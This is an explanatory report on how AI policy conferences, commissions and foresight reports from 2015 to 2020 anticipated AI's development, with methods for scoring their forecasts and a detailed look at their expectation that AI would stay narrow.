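# How well AI policy conferences, commissions and foresight reports of 2015 to 2020 anticipated what AI became

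## Which meetings and reports are being judged, and what were they for?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds systems to do things that people use intelligence for, such as recognising a face, translating a sentence or choosing a move in a game. The field dates from the 1950s and has had long slack periods, but it sped up around 2010. On a well-known test of labelling photographs, where people get about 5 per cent wrong by one measure, the best program's error rate fell from 26 per cent in 2011 to 3.5 per cent in 2015, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report. Governments, parliaments, universities and think tanks took notice, and between 2015 and 2020 they convened many conferences, commissions and study panels on how AI would affect society and how to respond.

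Advice about a technology depends on assumptions about its future, whether or not the adviser admits it. A committee that tells ministers to leave AI to the existing regulators is assuming something about the kind of AI those regulators will face. By December 2026, enough has happened to check these assumptions.

This report covers texts on AI published between January 2015 and December 2020 by bodies that a government, legislature, university, think tank or international organisation convened. It excludes books by single authors and the ethics codes that companies wrote for themselves. The word "convening" refers to both the body and its text.

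The final report of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) is the one text included here from outside the period, since it came out in March 2021. Congress created the commission in 2018, and the commissioners did almost all of their work in 2019 and 2020. They released an interim report in November 2019, but judging the commission on that report alone would leave out its conclusions.

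### The bodies and how they worked

The earliest meeting took place in January 2015, when AI researchers, economists, lawyers and philosophers spent a long weekend in San Juan at the invitation of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded the year before. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists sessions on automation and the economy, how and when human-level AI might come, whether machines might improve themselves at an accelerating rate, and law. The organisers kept the press out and let nobody publish a talk without the speaker's permission. The meeting produced an open letter with a list of research priorities, which reflected many of the attendees' views, according to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre whose staff spoke there.

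Two years later the Institute held a second conference, at Asilomar in California. Staff collected opinions from existing reports and condensed them into draft principles. They surveyed the attendees before the meeting, had small groups rewrite the drafts during it, and then polled everyone. They kept only wording that at least 90 per cent of participants supported, according to the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017). That procedure favours statements that hardly anyone objects to. The 23 statements in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are nearly all about what people should do, and none has a date.

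Stanford University hosts the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which plans to assemble a new panel every five years for at least a century. For its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), seventeen experts, most of them AI researchers, looked back fifteen years and forward fifteen in eight areas of life in a typical North American city, including transport, health care and employment. The report left out military uses because it focused on a city.

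Grosz, who headed the panel's oversight committee, and Stone, who chaired the panel, recall in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that they had expected several years to shape the project but cut the schedule when public interest in AI took off. This left the panel less varied in geography and discipline than they wanted. The members brainstormed online, drafted the sections in one full day in February 2016, and met again in July to pick the main messages. They deliberately gave little weight to positions they considered too optimistic or too pessimistic, so their forecasts would be right if the future turned out to be moderate.

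The White House produced two reports in the last months of the Obama administration. The October report surveyed the technology and made recommendations to federal agencies. A subcommittee with members from some twenty departments and agencies wrote it after officials had held five public workshops with universities and other partners and received 161 responses to a public request for comments. The second report, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), followed on 20 December. Written by economic and domestic policy staff, it covered jobs, wages and what the next administration might do about them.

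*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) has the narrowest scope of these texts. It came from a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. It covers only deliberate misuse of technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. It leaves out accidents, mass unemployment and races between competing developers, but calls such system-level threats "real, important, and urgent". The 26 authors worked from workshop notes and further research and sent the draft back to the attendees, though not every participant endorsed every finding.

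In June 2017 the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British parliament, appointed a thirteen-member Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of AI. The committee received 223 written submissions, questioned 57 witnesses in 22 sessions, visited the London laboratory DeepMind and took a lesson in programming a neural network, according to its report to the government, *AI in the UK*, published in April 2018. A second Lords committee published a follow-up, *No Room for Complacency*, in December 2020, but the Lords did not debate it until May 2022, according to Hansard (2022), the record of parliamentary debates.

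Two international groups drafted guidance on AI at almost the same time. The European Commission chose 52 experts from about 500 applicants, according to AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that won one of the seats. Their job was to write ethics guidelines and to make recommendations on policy and investment, as Smuha (2019) explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. The group published draft guidelines in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and issued the final version in April 2019. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, gathered more than 50 people from governments, business, universities and trade unions to draft principles that states could sign. All 36 members and six other countries signed them in May 2019, as AIhub reported in *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD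 Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Both texts are about how people ought to build and use AI, and they contain few forecasts.

The NSCAI had the widest brief and the most staff time. Its fifteen commissioners, led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, advised the president and Congress on AI and national security. They issued recommendations as they went because, they wrote in their *Final Report*, assessing such a technology at a single moment is "like trying to catch lightning in a bottle". Congress had put several of their recommendations into law before the report appeared.

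Three more texts serve as comparisons for particular questions. The US National Academies, which advise the American government at its request, published *Biodefense in the Age of Synthetic Biology* in 2018 and *Quantum Computing: Progress and Prospects* in 2019. Neither is a study of AI, but each records what leading specialists then expected from a field that later overlapped with AI. China's *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* of July 2017 is a government programme with targets, not the work of an independent panel. Its targets for 2030 show what the Chinese government thought possible by then.

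Several of these bodies shared members, and some of their reports cited others. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft commissioned the 2008–09 study that led to AI100, helped to organise Puerto Rico and later sat on the NSCAI. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson was on the Puerto Rico organising committee and the Stanford panel, and the lawyer Ryan Calo and the computer scientist David Parkes took part in both. The White House report cited the Stanford report for the history of the field, and the Lords report cited the Oxford report on the subject of forged emails. Agreement among several of the texts is therefore weaker evidence of good judgement than their number suggests.

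Some of the people who built the AI systems of the 2020s also took part in these meetings. DeepMind's founders helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference, and Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI at the end of that year, attended. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI and later among the founders of Anthropic, took part in the Oxford workshop. Lack of contact with the laboratories is therefore a poor excuse for anything those two meetings missed.

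| Text | Published | How far ahead the authors looked | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, Puerto Rico letter | January 2015 | No fixed date | AI researchers |
| One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence | September 2016 | 2030 | Public, industry, governments, researchers |
| National Science and Technology Council | October 2016 | 20 years, for general AI | US federal agencies |
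| Executive Office of the President | December 2016 | A decade or two | US policymakers |
| Future of Life Institute, Asilomar principles | January 2017 | No fixed date | Researchers and developers |
| China's national plan | July 2017 | 2030, with stages in 2020 and 2025 | Chinese ministries and local governments |
| Brundage and colleagues | February 2018 | Five years | Policymakers and AI researchers |
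| House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence | April 2018 | No fixed date | UK government |
| EU expert group | April 2019 | No fixed date | Developers and users of AI; the Commission |
| OECD principles | May 2019 | No fixed date | Signatory governments |
| National Academies, biology and quantum | 2018 and 2019 | No single date | US defence and intelligence agencies |
| NSCAI | November 2019; March 2021 | 2025 for military readiness | US president and Congress |

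Brundage and colleagues looked five years ahead, a period that ended in February 2023. The Stanford panel looked ahead to 2030 and the White House looked twenty years ahead, to 2036, so those periods have not ended yet.

### Narrow, general and general-purpose AI

Most of the AI that these panels discussed relied on machine learning. The White House report explained the method using a company that wants to catch fraudulent log-ins. The company collects past attempts, each marked fraudulent or honest, and sets some of them aside. It then picks a model, a mathematical formula with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the model's answers fit the remaining examples as closely as possible. The company then tests the model on the cases it set aside. If the answers are still accurate, the model has learned something that applies to new cases. Nobody writes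 the model's rule by hand, and nobody can easily work it out from the parameters afterwards, since a large model in 2016 commonly had hundreds of millions of them. Deep learning, the kind of machine learning behind most of the recent progress, uses a neural network, which has many layers of simple units that pass numbers from one layer to the next.

Narrow AI is a system built for one task or a small family of tasks. The National Science and Technology Council gave strategic games, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition as examples. The council's document defined general AI as a notional future system that appears at least as intelligent as a person "across the full range of cognitive tasks". The Lords made nearly the same distinction and said they would use "artificial intelligence" to mean the narrow kind unless they stated otherwise.

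The general-purpose models that arrived fall awkwardly between narrow and general AI. A general-purpose model is one trained model that people can put to many uses without rebuilding it for each, and the main example is the large language model. Its training task, predicting the next word or piece of a word throughout a very large collection of text, looks narrow. But a model cannot do this well without picking up grammar, facts, how arguments are structured and the conventions of computer code, and a user can then draw on any of these by typing a request. Such a model need not be general AI, since it may draft a contract and debug a program but still fail at something an ordinary person does without thinking.

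Scaling means improving models mainly by training them with more data and compute, usually with more parameters too. Compute is the computing power used in training, measured in arithmetic operations. OpenAI's language model GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019. GPT-3, a year later, had 175 billion and a very similar design, and its training took about 3 × 10²³ operations. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers had reported that a language model's prediction error falls along a smooth, predictable curve as parameters, data and compute grow. That gave companies a reason to spend, because they could estimate in advance how much better a larger model would predict, though not which new abilities it would have.

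### What happened between 2016 and 2026

Of the main texts, only the NSCAI's final report came out after GPT-3. The other panels had finished before anyone outside a few laboratories could try a model that would attempt a new task when asked in writing.

| Date | In AI | On the panels |
|---|---|---|
| March 2016 | DeepMind's program AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, by four games to one. | The Stanford panel drafted its sections the month before. |
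| June 2017 | Google researchers publish the transformer, a neural network design that learns which words in a passage bear on which others and processes them in parallel. Nearly all large language models since then use it. | The House of Lords appoints its committee. |
| February 2019 | OpenAI announces GPT-2, which writes passable paragraphs, and at first withholds the full version for fear of misuse. | The EU experts are revising their draft guidelines. |
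| May 2020 | OpenAI presents GPT-3, which can pick up a task from a few examples in the request. | The NSCAI is between its two interim reports. |
| November 2022 | OpenAI opens ChatGPT, a language model in the form of a conversation, to the public. | The Oxford authors' five-year window has three months left. |
| March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4. | The Future of Life Institute, host of Puerto Rico and Asilomar, calls for a six-month pause in training anything more powerful. |
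| September 2024 | OpenAI releases o1, the first widely available reasoning model, trained to work through a problem in many written steps before it answers. | |
| 2025 | Companies sell agents: models that operate software, run code and carry a task through many steps with little supervision. | The Stanford panel's forecast period is two-thirds over. |
| December 2026 | The leading systems are general-purpose models. The same model converses, writes and runs software, works on research mathematics and acts as an agent on long tasks. | The third AI100 panel has reported. |

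## How can a report that makes few dated predictions be scored?

The panels decided how far ahead to look, but they tied few of their statements to a year and hardly any to a probability. Grading the statements therefore has to start with sorting them by kind. AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016), a summary of a few pages by Stanford's 2016 panel, contains five kinds, and the same five appear in the other texts.

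### Five kinds of statement and five verdicts

A dated forecast names an event and a year. For example, the panel wrote that by 2030 North American cities and federal agencies "will rely heavily upon" AI in law enforcement and border administration. Readers can check this in 2030 by looking at how police and border agencies use AI, though they could still disagree about what counts as heavy reliance.

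The clearest undated forecast in the overview is "Autonomous transportation will soon be commonplace." The panel's time frame was fifteen years, so "soon" must mean well under fifteen years, and ten have now passed.

A denial is a statement that something will not happen. The panel, for example, saw "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible". One counterexample would refute a denial, but it can be confirmed only if it sets a time limit, and "on the horizon" is a vague one. Denials matter as much as forecasts because a minister who believes that something will not happen will not plan for it.

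The panel also wrote that "AI-based applications could improve health outcomes". Only proof that the improvement was impossible would contradict a "could" statement like this, but the statement is still evidence that the panel had thought of the possibility.

Recommendations can usually be scored by checking the premises they rest on, since the advice itself is neither true nor false. The panel wanted incentives for sharing health data and the removal of "overbearing" obstacles. That advice makes sense only if scarce data and heavy rules were holding medical AI back, which can be checked even if nobody took the advice.

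Sorting the statements does not fix vague wording. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) reviewed old forecasts for Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, to learn how far to trust new ones. Some were easy to check, such as a 1980 forecast that the world's population would grow from 4.1 billion in 1975 to 6.35 billion in 2000. Others were too vague to grade. A 1964 forecast said a central data store with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991, but the decade in which this came true depends on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of people. Muehlhauser accepts that a vague forecast can still be graded if every reasonable reading gives the same answer. The five verdicts below follow that rule.

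| Verdict | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Borne out | On every reasonable reading, events matched the claim within the time the authors allowed. |
| Partly borne out | One part of the claim came true and another did not, or the thing happened later or on a clearly smaller scale than the authors wrote. |
| Wrong | On every reasonable reading, the time ran out without the event, or something that the authors ruled out has happened. |
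| Not yet decidable | The deadline falls after December 2026, and events so far leave both outcomes open. |
| Too vague to score | Reasonable readings give opposite answers, or no possible event would count against the claim. |

A prediction with a 2030 deadline can be scored earlier if the event has already happened. Most statements that something "could" happen are too vague to score. A recommendation is scored on whether the premise behind it was right.

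### Turning words into probabilities

Verdicts take no account of confidence, and a panel that called something certain and was wrong did worse than one that called it likely and was wrong. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, does take account of it. For N forecasts,

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. Somebody who answers 50 per cent every time scores 0.25.

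Forecasters get the best score, on average, by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance of an event is q but announces p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, so the expected score is lowest, and therefore best, when p = q. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70 per cent can expect a score of 0.21 by announcing 70 per cent and 0.25 by announcing 90 per cent.

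The Stanford panel gave no probability with its sentence on autonomous transport, so a reader who wants to score it has to choose one. Suppose the sentence is false, as the evidence on self-driving cars in a later section suggests. "Will" sounds confident, and if it means 90 per cent, the squared error is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. But a committee may well agree on "will" when most of its members think the outcome only probable, and at 70 per cent the error is 0.49. The reader's choice of number changes the score by 0.32, which is more than the 0.25 difference between a perfect forecast and one of 50 per cent.

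Averaging over many statements does not remove the problem. Suppose a panel called ten events likely and six of them happened. If "likely" means 60 per cent, the panel's Brier score is 0.24, slightly better than the 0.25 for always saying 50 per cent, since lower scores are better. If it means 90 per cent, the panel scores 0.33, which is worse than always saying 50 per cent.

The Brier score suits forecasts stated as numerical probabilities. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, used it on the predictions that Open Philanthropy's staff make when they investigate grants, and reported that longer time horizons did not hurt accuracy. The score also suits the surveys of the period in which AI researchers gave probabilities. The panels' prose has to be scored mainly by the verdicts.

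### How others have graded old forecasts

The most favourable result comes from Kott and Perconti (2018), two scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, they collected forecasts made in the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020, from five sources that included a think-tank study, a news magazine article and a thriller. They reduced the forecasts to 81 statements and asked ten senior army scientists to grade them from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Between four and ten of the scientists graded each statement. A statement counted as true if someone in any technologically developed country had built and tested a finished system, offered it for sale or put it into service, even experimentally.

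The average grade was 0.76. By a looser measure, 81 per cent of the statements earned at least half marks, and by the loosest, 89 per cent pointed to a line of research that had advanced and was still active. Before grading, Kott and Perconti threw out statements too vague to assess, and they rewrote claims that something was possible if research went well as plain assertions that it would exist. Applied to AI policy reports, the same procedure would discard a good many sentences and turn many of the "could" statements into forecasts that their writers never intended.

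Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, used a much harder test. Each forecast gave a year, and it succeeded only if the event came early or late by no more than 30 per cent of the time between the forecast and that year. For a forecast made in 2016 about 2030, the window would run from late 2025 to early 2034. Kott and Perconti report success rates of 38 to 39 per cent for forecasts of up to ten years and 14 per cent for longer ones.

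Much of the gap between 14 per cent and 76 per cent probably comes from the scoring rules. Fye and colleagues required a forecast to get the year right, while Kott and Perconti required only that the technology exist somewhere by the deadline. By Kott and Perconti's rule, one commercial driverless taxi service would make a forecast of autonomous transport correct. The Stanford panel wrote "commonplace", so its forecast has to be judged by how many people use the technology.

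Fye and colleagues also tested nine attributes of a forecast, and only two made a statistically significant difference: the method and the time horizon. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, gave the most accurate forecasts. Expert forecasts had the most events that eventually happened, so experts were better at predicting whether something would happen than when. The convenings of 2015 to 2020 relied mostly on expert judgement, so one would expect them to do better on the direction of change than on its timing. Forecasts from government documents needed more interpretation than others but succeeded about as often.

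Scores also depend on the subject. Kott and Perconti's scientists gave an average of 0.87 to statements about sensing, cyber operations and command systems, and 0.65 to statements about weapons, armour and vehicles. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, found a similar split. A panel of technologists and futurists graded a hundred innovations that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in 1967 as very likely by 2000. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely, but about 80 per cent of those on computers and communications were right. Albright attributed this to falling costs and rising performance in computing, which were already visible in 1967 and gave forecasters a steady trend to extend. Forecasters of AI in 2016 had such a trend for computing power, but no comparable curve linking it to what AI systems would be able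 to do.

None of these studies persuaded Muehlhauser that anyone knows how accurate long-range forecasts are. *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), a follow-up to the work of Fye and colleagues that Open Philanthropy paid for, set out to check at least 400 more forecasts. Muehlhauser found these results hard to learn from too, partly because of the same vague wording and missing probabilities.

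Old forecasts about AI are also hard to score because people misquote them. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many of the famous ones to their sources. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon did write in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in the same passage he expected people to keep the advantage in rough manual work, some problem-solving and face-to-face services. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. The sample is also skewed. Of 65 published forecasts of human-level AI in one well-known collection, 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s and people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Most early AI papers contain no forecast of the field's progress,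 and Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason to publish one.

### What the panels left out

Kott and Perconti counted the predicted technologies that failed to appear but not those that appeared without being predicted, a limitation they call more profound than the study's others. An army that fails to foresee a new weapon may suffer more than one that waits for a weapon that never comes.

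Precision and recall distinguish a panel's wrong predictions from the developments it missed. Precision is the share of the panel's predictions that came true. Recall is the share of important later developments that the panel had foreseen. If a panel makes ten scorable predictions and seven come true, its precision is 7/10, or 0.70. If twelve developments turned out to matter and the panel had foreseen three of them, its recall is 3/12, or 0.25. The other four correct predictions were about things that turned out not to matter much. A panel can bring its precision close to 1 by predicting only what everyone expects, but this will lower its recall.

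Precision needs only the old text and the facts. Recall also needs a list of what turned out to matter, and a grader who writes that list can make any panel look wise or foolish. It is safer to borrow a list that somebody else drew up for another purpose. AI100's third panel, with twelve members under the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, published one on 10 November 2026 to take stock of the previous five years. Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, gives its twelve takeaways in full. In short form they are:

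1. Scaling drove the main advances in generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or code), but is running into limits of data and compute, and the leading edge is shifting towards reasoning.
2. AI is already transforming the creative industries, mathematics and software development.
3. AI is transforming science and shortening research.
4. Investment in AI infrastructure is unprecedented, raises fears of a bubble and strains energy and water supplies.
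5. A small number of American and Chinese organisations dominate the most advanced AI.
6. Cybersecurity has become a major area of risk.
7. Military AI has become a transformative force in real wars.
8. People can no longer assume that photographs and recordings are trustworthy evidence.
9. The public has had little say in how companies and governments develop and use AI.
10. Risks that once looked like science fiction are emerging, and older ethical concerns need more attention.
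11. Rules for AI are fragmented, and governments increasingly treat them as a matter of national security.
12. The pace of the past five years was unprecedented, and few people predicted it.

The earlier panels' recall is measured against this list. A panel earns credit for an item only if it identified that specific development. Writing that AI will affect security, for instance, does not count as foreseeing the sixth item.

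The key has faults. Its authors chose the items in 2026, knowing what had happened, and a panel in 2031 may choose differently. They admit this, writing, "This report will be out of date by the time you read it" (quoted in Constantin (2026), *Stanford AI100 report*). They also looked back only to 2021, so a panel that correctly foresaw something important in 2018 may get no credit for it.

AI100 also has a stake in the assessment, since its own 2016 report is among the texts being examined. Its standing committee recruits a panel for each report, but the computer scientist Toby Walsh sat on both the 2021 and the 2026 panels, and each panel returns to the same standing questions. AI100 does examine its own record, though this is still self-assessment. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), the notice for a talk that Wooldridge gave on 18 November, describes him revisiting the 2021 panel's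 predictions and asking why insiders underestimated how far scaling would go.

Some of the items are in dispute. The first is that scaling produced the main advances and is running into limits. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, which gives scaling a smaller role. On investment, the panel writes that "AI is not yet paying its way", because the benefits do not show up in economic statistics or in companies' returns. A few good years could overturn that judgment. It is fairer to score an earlier panel on whether it foresaw the subject of a dispute, such as a vast building boom, than on whether it agreed with the 2026 panel.

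### How Stanford's next panel annotated the 2016 report

AI100 had revisited its first report once before. When the second panel reported in September 2021, it added notes to the online version of the 2016 text wherever a comparison seemed illuminating. *Annotations on the 2016 Report* (Littman, Ajunwa, Berger et al., 2021) summarises the main notes.

Littman and colleagues began with the military uses that the 2016 panel had left out, since by 2021 governments were treating AI, and a supposed race to lead in it, as a matter of national security. The panel had also tended to pair each possible harm with a better future that society could reach "through careful deployment". Littman and colleagues write that by 2021 many of the harms were no longer hypothetical, and that better technology alone would not solve them. They traced the change through the two reports' use of words such as "bias",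 "privacy" and "safety".

These are mostly comments on what the first panel left out or played down, so they concern recall. In the summary, Littman and colleagues grade no individual forecast. They pass over the sentence on autonomous transport, although five years had passed since the first panel wrote "soon". One of them, the roboticist Julie Shah, had also sat on the 2016 panel. The notes are a useful guide to how expert concerns shifted in five years, but they barely address whether the forecasts were accurate.

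### Is it fair to grade foresight at all?

Many people who write such reports would say they were exploring several futures so that nobody is unprepared, not trying to predict, and that a scenario that did not happen may still have been useful. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a study by the National Research Council, an American advisory body, states that accuracy "is not necessarily required for a successful forecast" and that a forecast succeeds if people make better decisions than they would have made without it. John Vanston, the chairman of a forecasting firm in Austin, goes further, arguing that the best forecasts often fail to come true because decision makers act on them and prevent the bad outcome.

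Vanston's point holds for warnings that somebody heeded. If a panel warned of an attack, a government fixed the vulnerability and no attack came, it would be unreasonable to call the warning wrong. But anyone defending a warning this way has to name who acted and what they did. The point does not help with promises, since nobody set out to stop autonomous transport from becoming commonplace. It does not help with omissions either, because nobody can act on a warning that a panel never gave.

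The National Research Council's test is harder to apply, since nobody can rerun 2016 without the Stanford report and compare the decisions. The committee concedes that a decision can be judged only in hindsight. Ten years on, we can check the report's choice of topics. A panel has limited pages and ministers have limited time, so every choice of topic implies a claim about what deserves attention. Stanford's panel made the claim openly, saying that its eight areas were the ones where AI was having, or was "projected to have", the greatest impact. They included home robots and entertainment but not mathematics or software development, two of the three fields that the 2026 panel names as already transformed.

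The defence does make recall matter more than precision. A panel that wants to prepare its readers should list dangers that have perhaps a one in ten chance of happening, if they would be bad enough, and most of those dangers will not materialise. Low precision is therefore acceptable, but low recall is a real failure because people prepare only for the dangers on the list.

### Hindsight and the forecaster who assumes no change

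Hindsight bias is the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee than it was, once one knows what happened. Muehlhauser encountered this problem with "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence", a 1965 report in which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the AI methods of the day. Reading it half a century later, Muehlhauser found the criticisms largely correct and impressive, but admitted having no way to know how they would have seemed to someone who did not know what came next.

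The bias can help or hurt a panel. A grader who knows about chatbots may see them in a vague line about machines that adapt to people's personalities, and credit the panel with a prediction it didn't make. The same grader may blame a panel for missing something that hardly anyone foresaw. Graders can limit both errors by deciding what a sentence means from the surrounding text before looking at what happened, and by judging each panel only on the evidence available at the time. The January 2020 result on how language models improve with scale was available to the NSCAI before its final report, but the 2016 Stanford panel could not have known about it.

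A grader also needs a baseline to compare a panel with, because some predictions are easy. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent years scoring political experts, chose questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's borders would expand, contract or stay the same. Random guessing among three answers would be right a third of the time, so an expert has to do better than that. Kott and Perconti cite a 1981 exercise in which forecasters said whether each of 18 developments in mental health care would happen within thirty years, and got 13 right. That is 72 per cent, but someone tossing a coin would get 13 or more right about one time in twenty.

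The panels' statements rarely come with a fixed set of answers, so it is more practical to compare the panels with a forecaster who assumes no change. This forecaster did no research in 2016 and gave every proposed change a 10 per cent chance. If autonomous transport is not commonplace, the forecaster scores 0.01 on it, against 0.49 or 0.81 for the Stanford panel. On the ten "likely" events of which six happened, the forecaster scores 0.49, which is worse than the panel's score whether "likely" means 60 per cent or 90. The forecaster also expected no superhuman robots, so a panel that correctly ruled them out earns no credit for its research. A panel that assumed AI would stay narrow was also making the same guess as the no-change forecaster.

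## Did they expect AI to become general?

Most of the panels expected AI to stay narrow for as long as anyone would be using their advice. The National Science and Technology Council made the fullest case for this in the White House report of October 2016. It wrote that a "broad chasm" seemed to separate narrow AI from general AI, and that decades of attempts to cross it by expanding narrow systems had made little headway. It reported that private-sector experts agreed general AI was at least decades away, and it shared their view. In the covering letter, the president's science adviser, John Holdren, and the chief technology officer, Megan Smith, wrote that machines were "very unlikely" to match people's broad intelligence within 20 years.

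The council gave its reasoning in a footnote. It described narrow AI as a collection of separate problems, which researchers solve with some shared methods and some algorithms specific to each problem. Because every application seemed to need its own methods, nobody had managed to generalise one solution. The majority view was that narrow methods therefore do not lead towards general AI, so general AI is a long way off.

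In September 2016, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence said that each application "requires years of focused research and a careful, unique construction", and that nothing its panel had looked at was "general purpose" AI. The panel expected large increases by 2030 in "similarly targeted applications" such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. However, the study's chapter on definitions treats intelligence as a spectrum, on which a pocket calculator differs from a human brain in scale, speed, autonomy and generality but not in kind. The panel did not ask whether, on that view, a much larger system might also be more general.

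In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, drawing on written evidence from Michael Wooldridge, wrote that there had been "little to no progress" towards general AI. Eight years later Wooldridge chaired the AI100 panel that named scaling as the main source of progress. The committee thought the real opportunities and risks of AI were "far more mundane" than superintelligent machines. Its members had heard a more ambitious view when they visited DeepMind in September 2017, where their hosts included its founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. The committee's note of the visit lists the world's first general-purpose learning machine, able to adapt to any task, among the company's objectives.

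The American commissioners reported last, in March 2021, ten months after GPT-3 was introduced. In *AI in Context*, part of NSCAI's final report, they described AI to date as having "narrow and deep competencies" and wrote that even the most capable systems lacked commonsense reasoning.

### Does every application need its own system?

In 2016 it was fair to say that each task needed its own AI system. A firm that wanted to translate documents and sort photographs trained a separate system for each, using different examples. But the Stanford panel relied on this claim for forecasts that run to 2030, and it held for about four years.

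OpenAI's GPT-2 was the first clear sign against the expectation that AI would stay specialised. Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, trained the model only to predict the next word in some eight million web pages, then tested it on other skills without training it on them. It answered questions about a passage. It summarised articles when the researchers put "TL;DR:" after them, though the summaries were barely better than three sentences picked at random. It also translated French into English, badly, even though the researchers had tried to remove pages that were not in English. Specialised systems still did better at most of these tasks.

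A year later the general model was outperforming some specialised ones. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) showed that a few worked examples in the request could adapt GPT-3 to a new task without further training. GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly every time and three-digit numbers about 80 per cent of the time. On one set of trivia questions it did better than models that other researchers had trained to answer such questions from memory.

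By 2026 each of the leading systems could do many kinds of task. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in the field, can therefore test the same model on many benchmarks and combine the results into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A single index would have meant little in 2016, when the program that beat Lee Sedol at Go could not label a photograph. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, against a previous high of 169. Epoch's analysis from September 2026 found that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024.

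The claim about specialised construction is wrong, though it partly holds, because engineers still gain a good deal by fitting tools and instructions around a general model. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on it with the standard test setup and 100 per cent with one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That adaptation cannot have taken years, since the benchmark came out only in March 2026.

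### Could narrow methods lead towards general AI?

On one reading, the council was right about this, because nobody built a system that could draft a contract by enlarging a Go program. DeepMind did apply its Go methods to chess, as the Lords noted, but chess is also a board game.

The council's footnote, however, is about methods. In it, the council argued that no single narrow solution could produce behaviour "of general applicability". Yet enlarging one solution to the narrow task of predicting the next word produced that behaviour. Enlargement was not enough on its own. The transformer had to come first, and later models also learned from people's ratings of their answers and from reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error in which the system gets rewards for good results. Jared Kaplan thinks better algorithms have contributed most in recent years. But all of these advances improved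 deep learning, the method behind the narrow systems of 2016, rather than replacing it. The second claim was therefore also wrong about the direction of progress, though whether the same methods can lead all the way to general AI is a separate question.

The National Science and Technology Council's own report contained a better guide. During the workshops, officials asked researchers what would show that general AI was approaching, and the council sorted their answers into three kinds of warning sign.

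To judge whether AI was becoming more general, some researchers would watch for single systems that could handle a wider range of loosely structured tasks, such as a robot that did all routine housecleaning as well as a person. Others would look for one method that could do what had previously taken several. The rest named particular technical problems, above all transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned in one task to another. For example, a model trained to translate English into Spanish might learn to translate Chinese into French or write Russian poetry much faster than a model starting from nothing.

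Transfer learning arrived within four years, in nearly the form the researchers described. So did the single method, with engineers using transformers for text, images, speech and computer code by the early 2020s. The sign about breadth has appeared only in part. General-purpose models can do a huge range of work on a screen, but the cleaning robot has not arrived. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave such models a simulated humanoid body and ten tasks, and the best model succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

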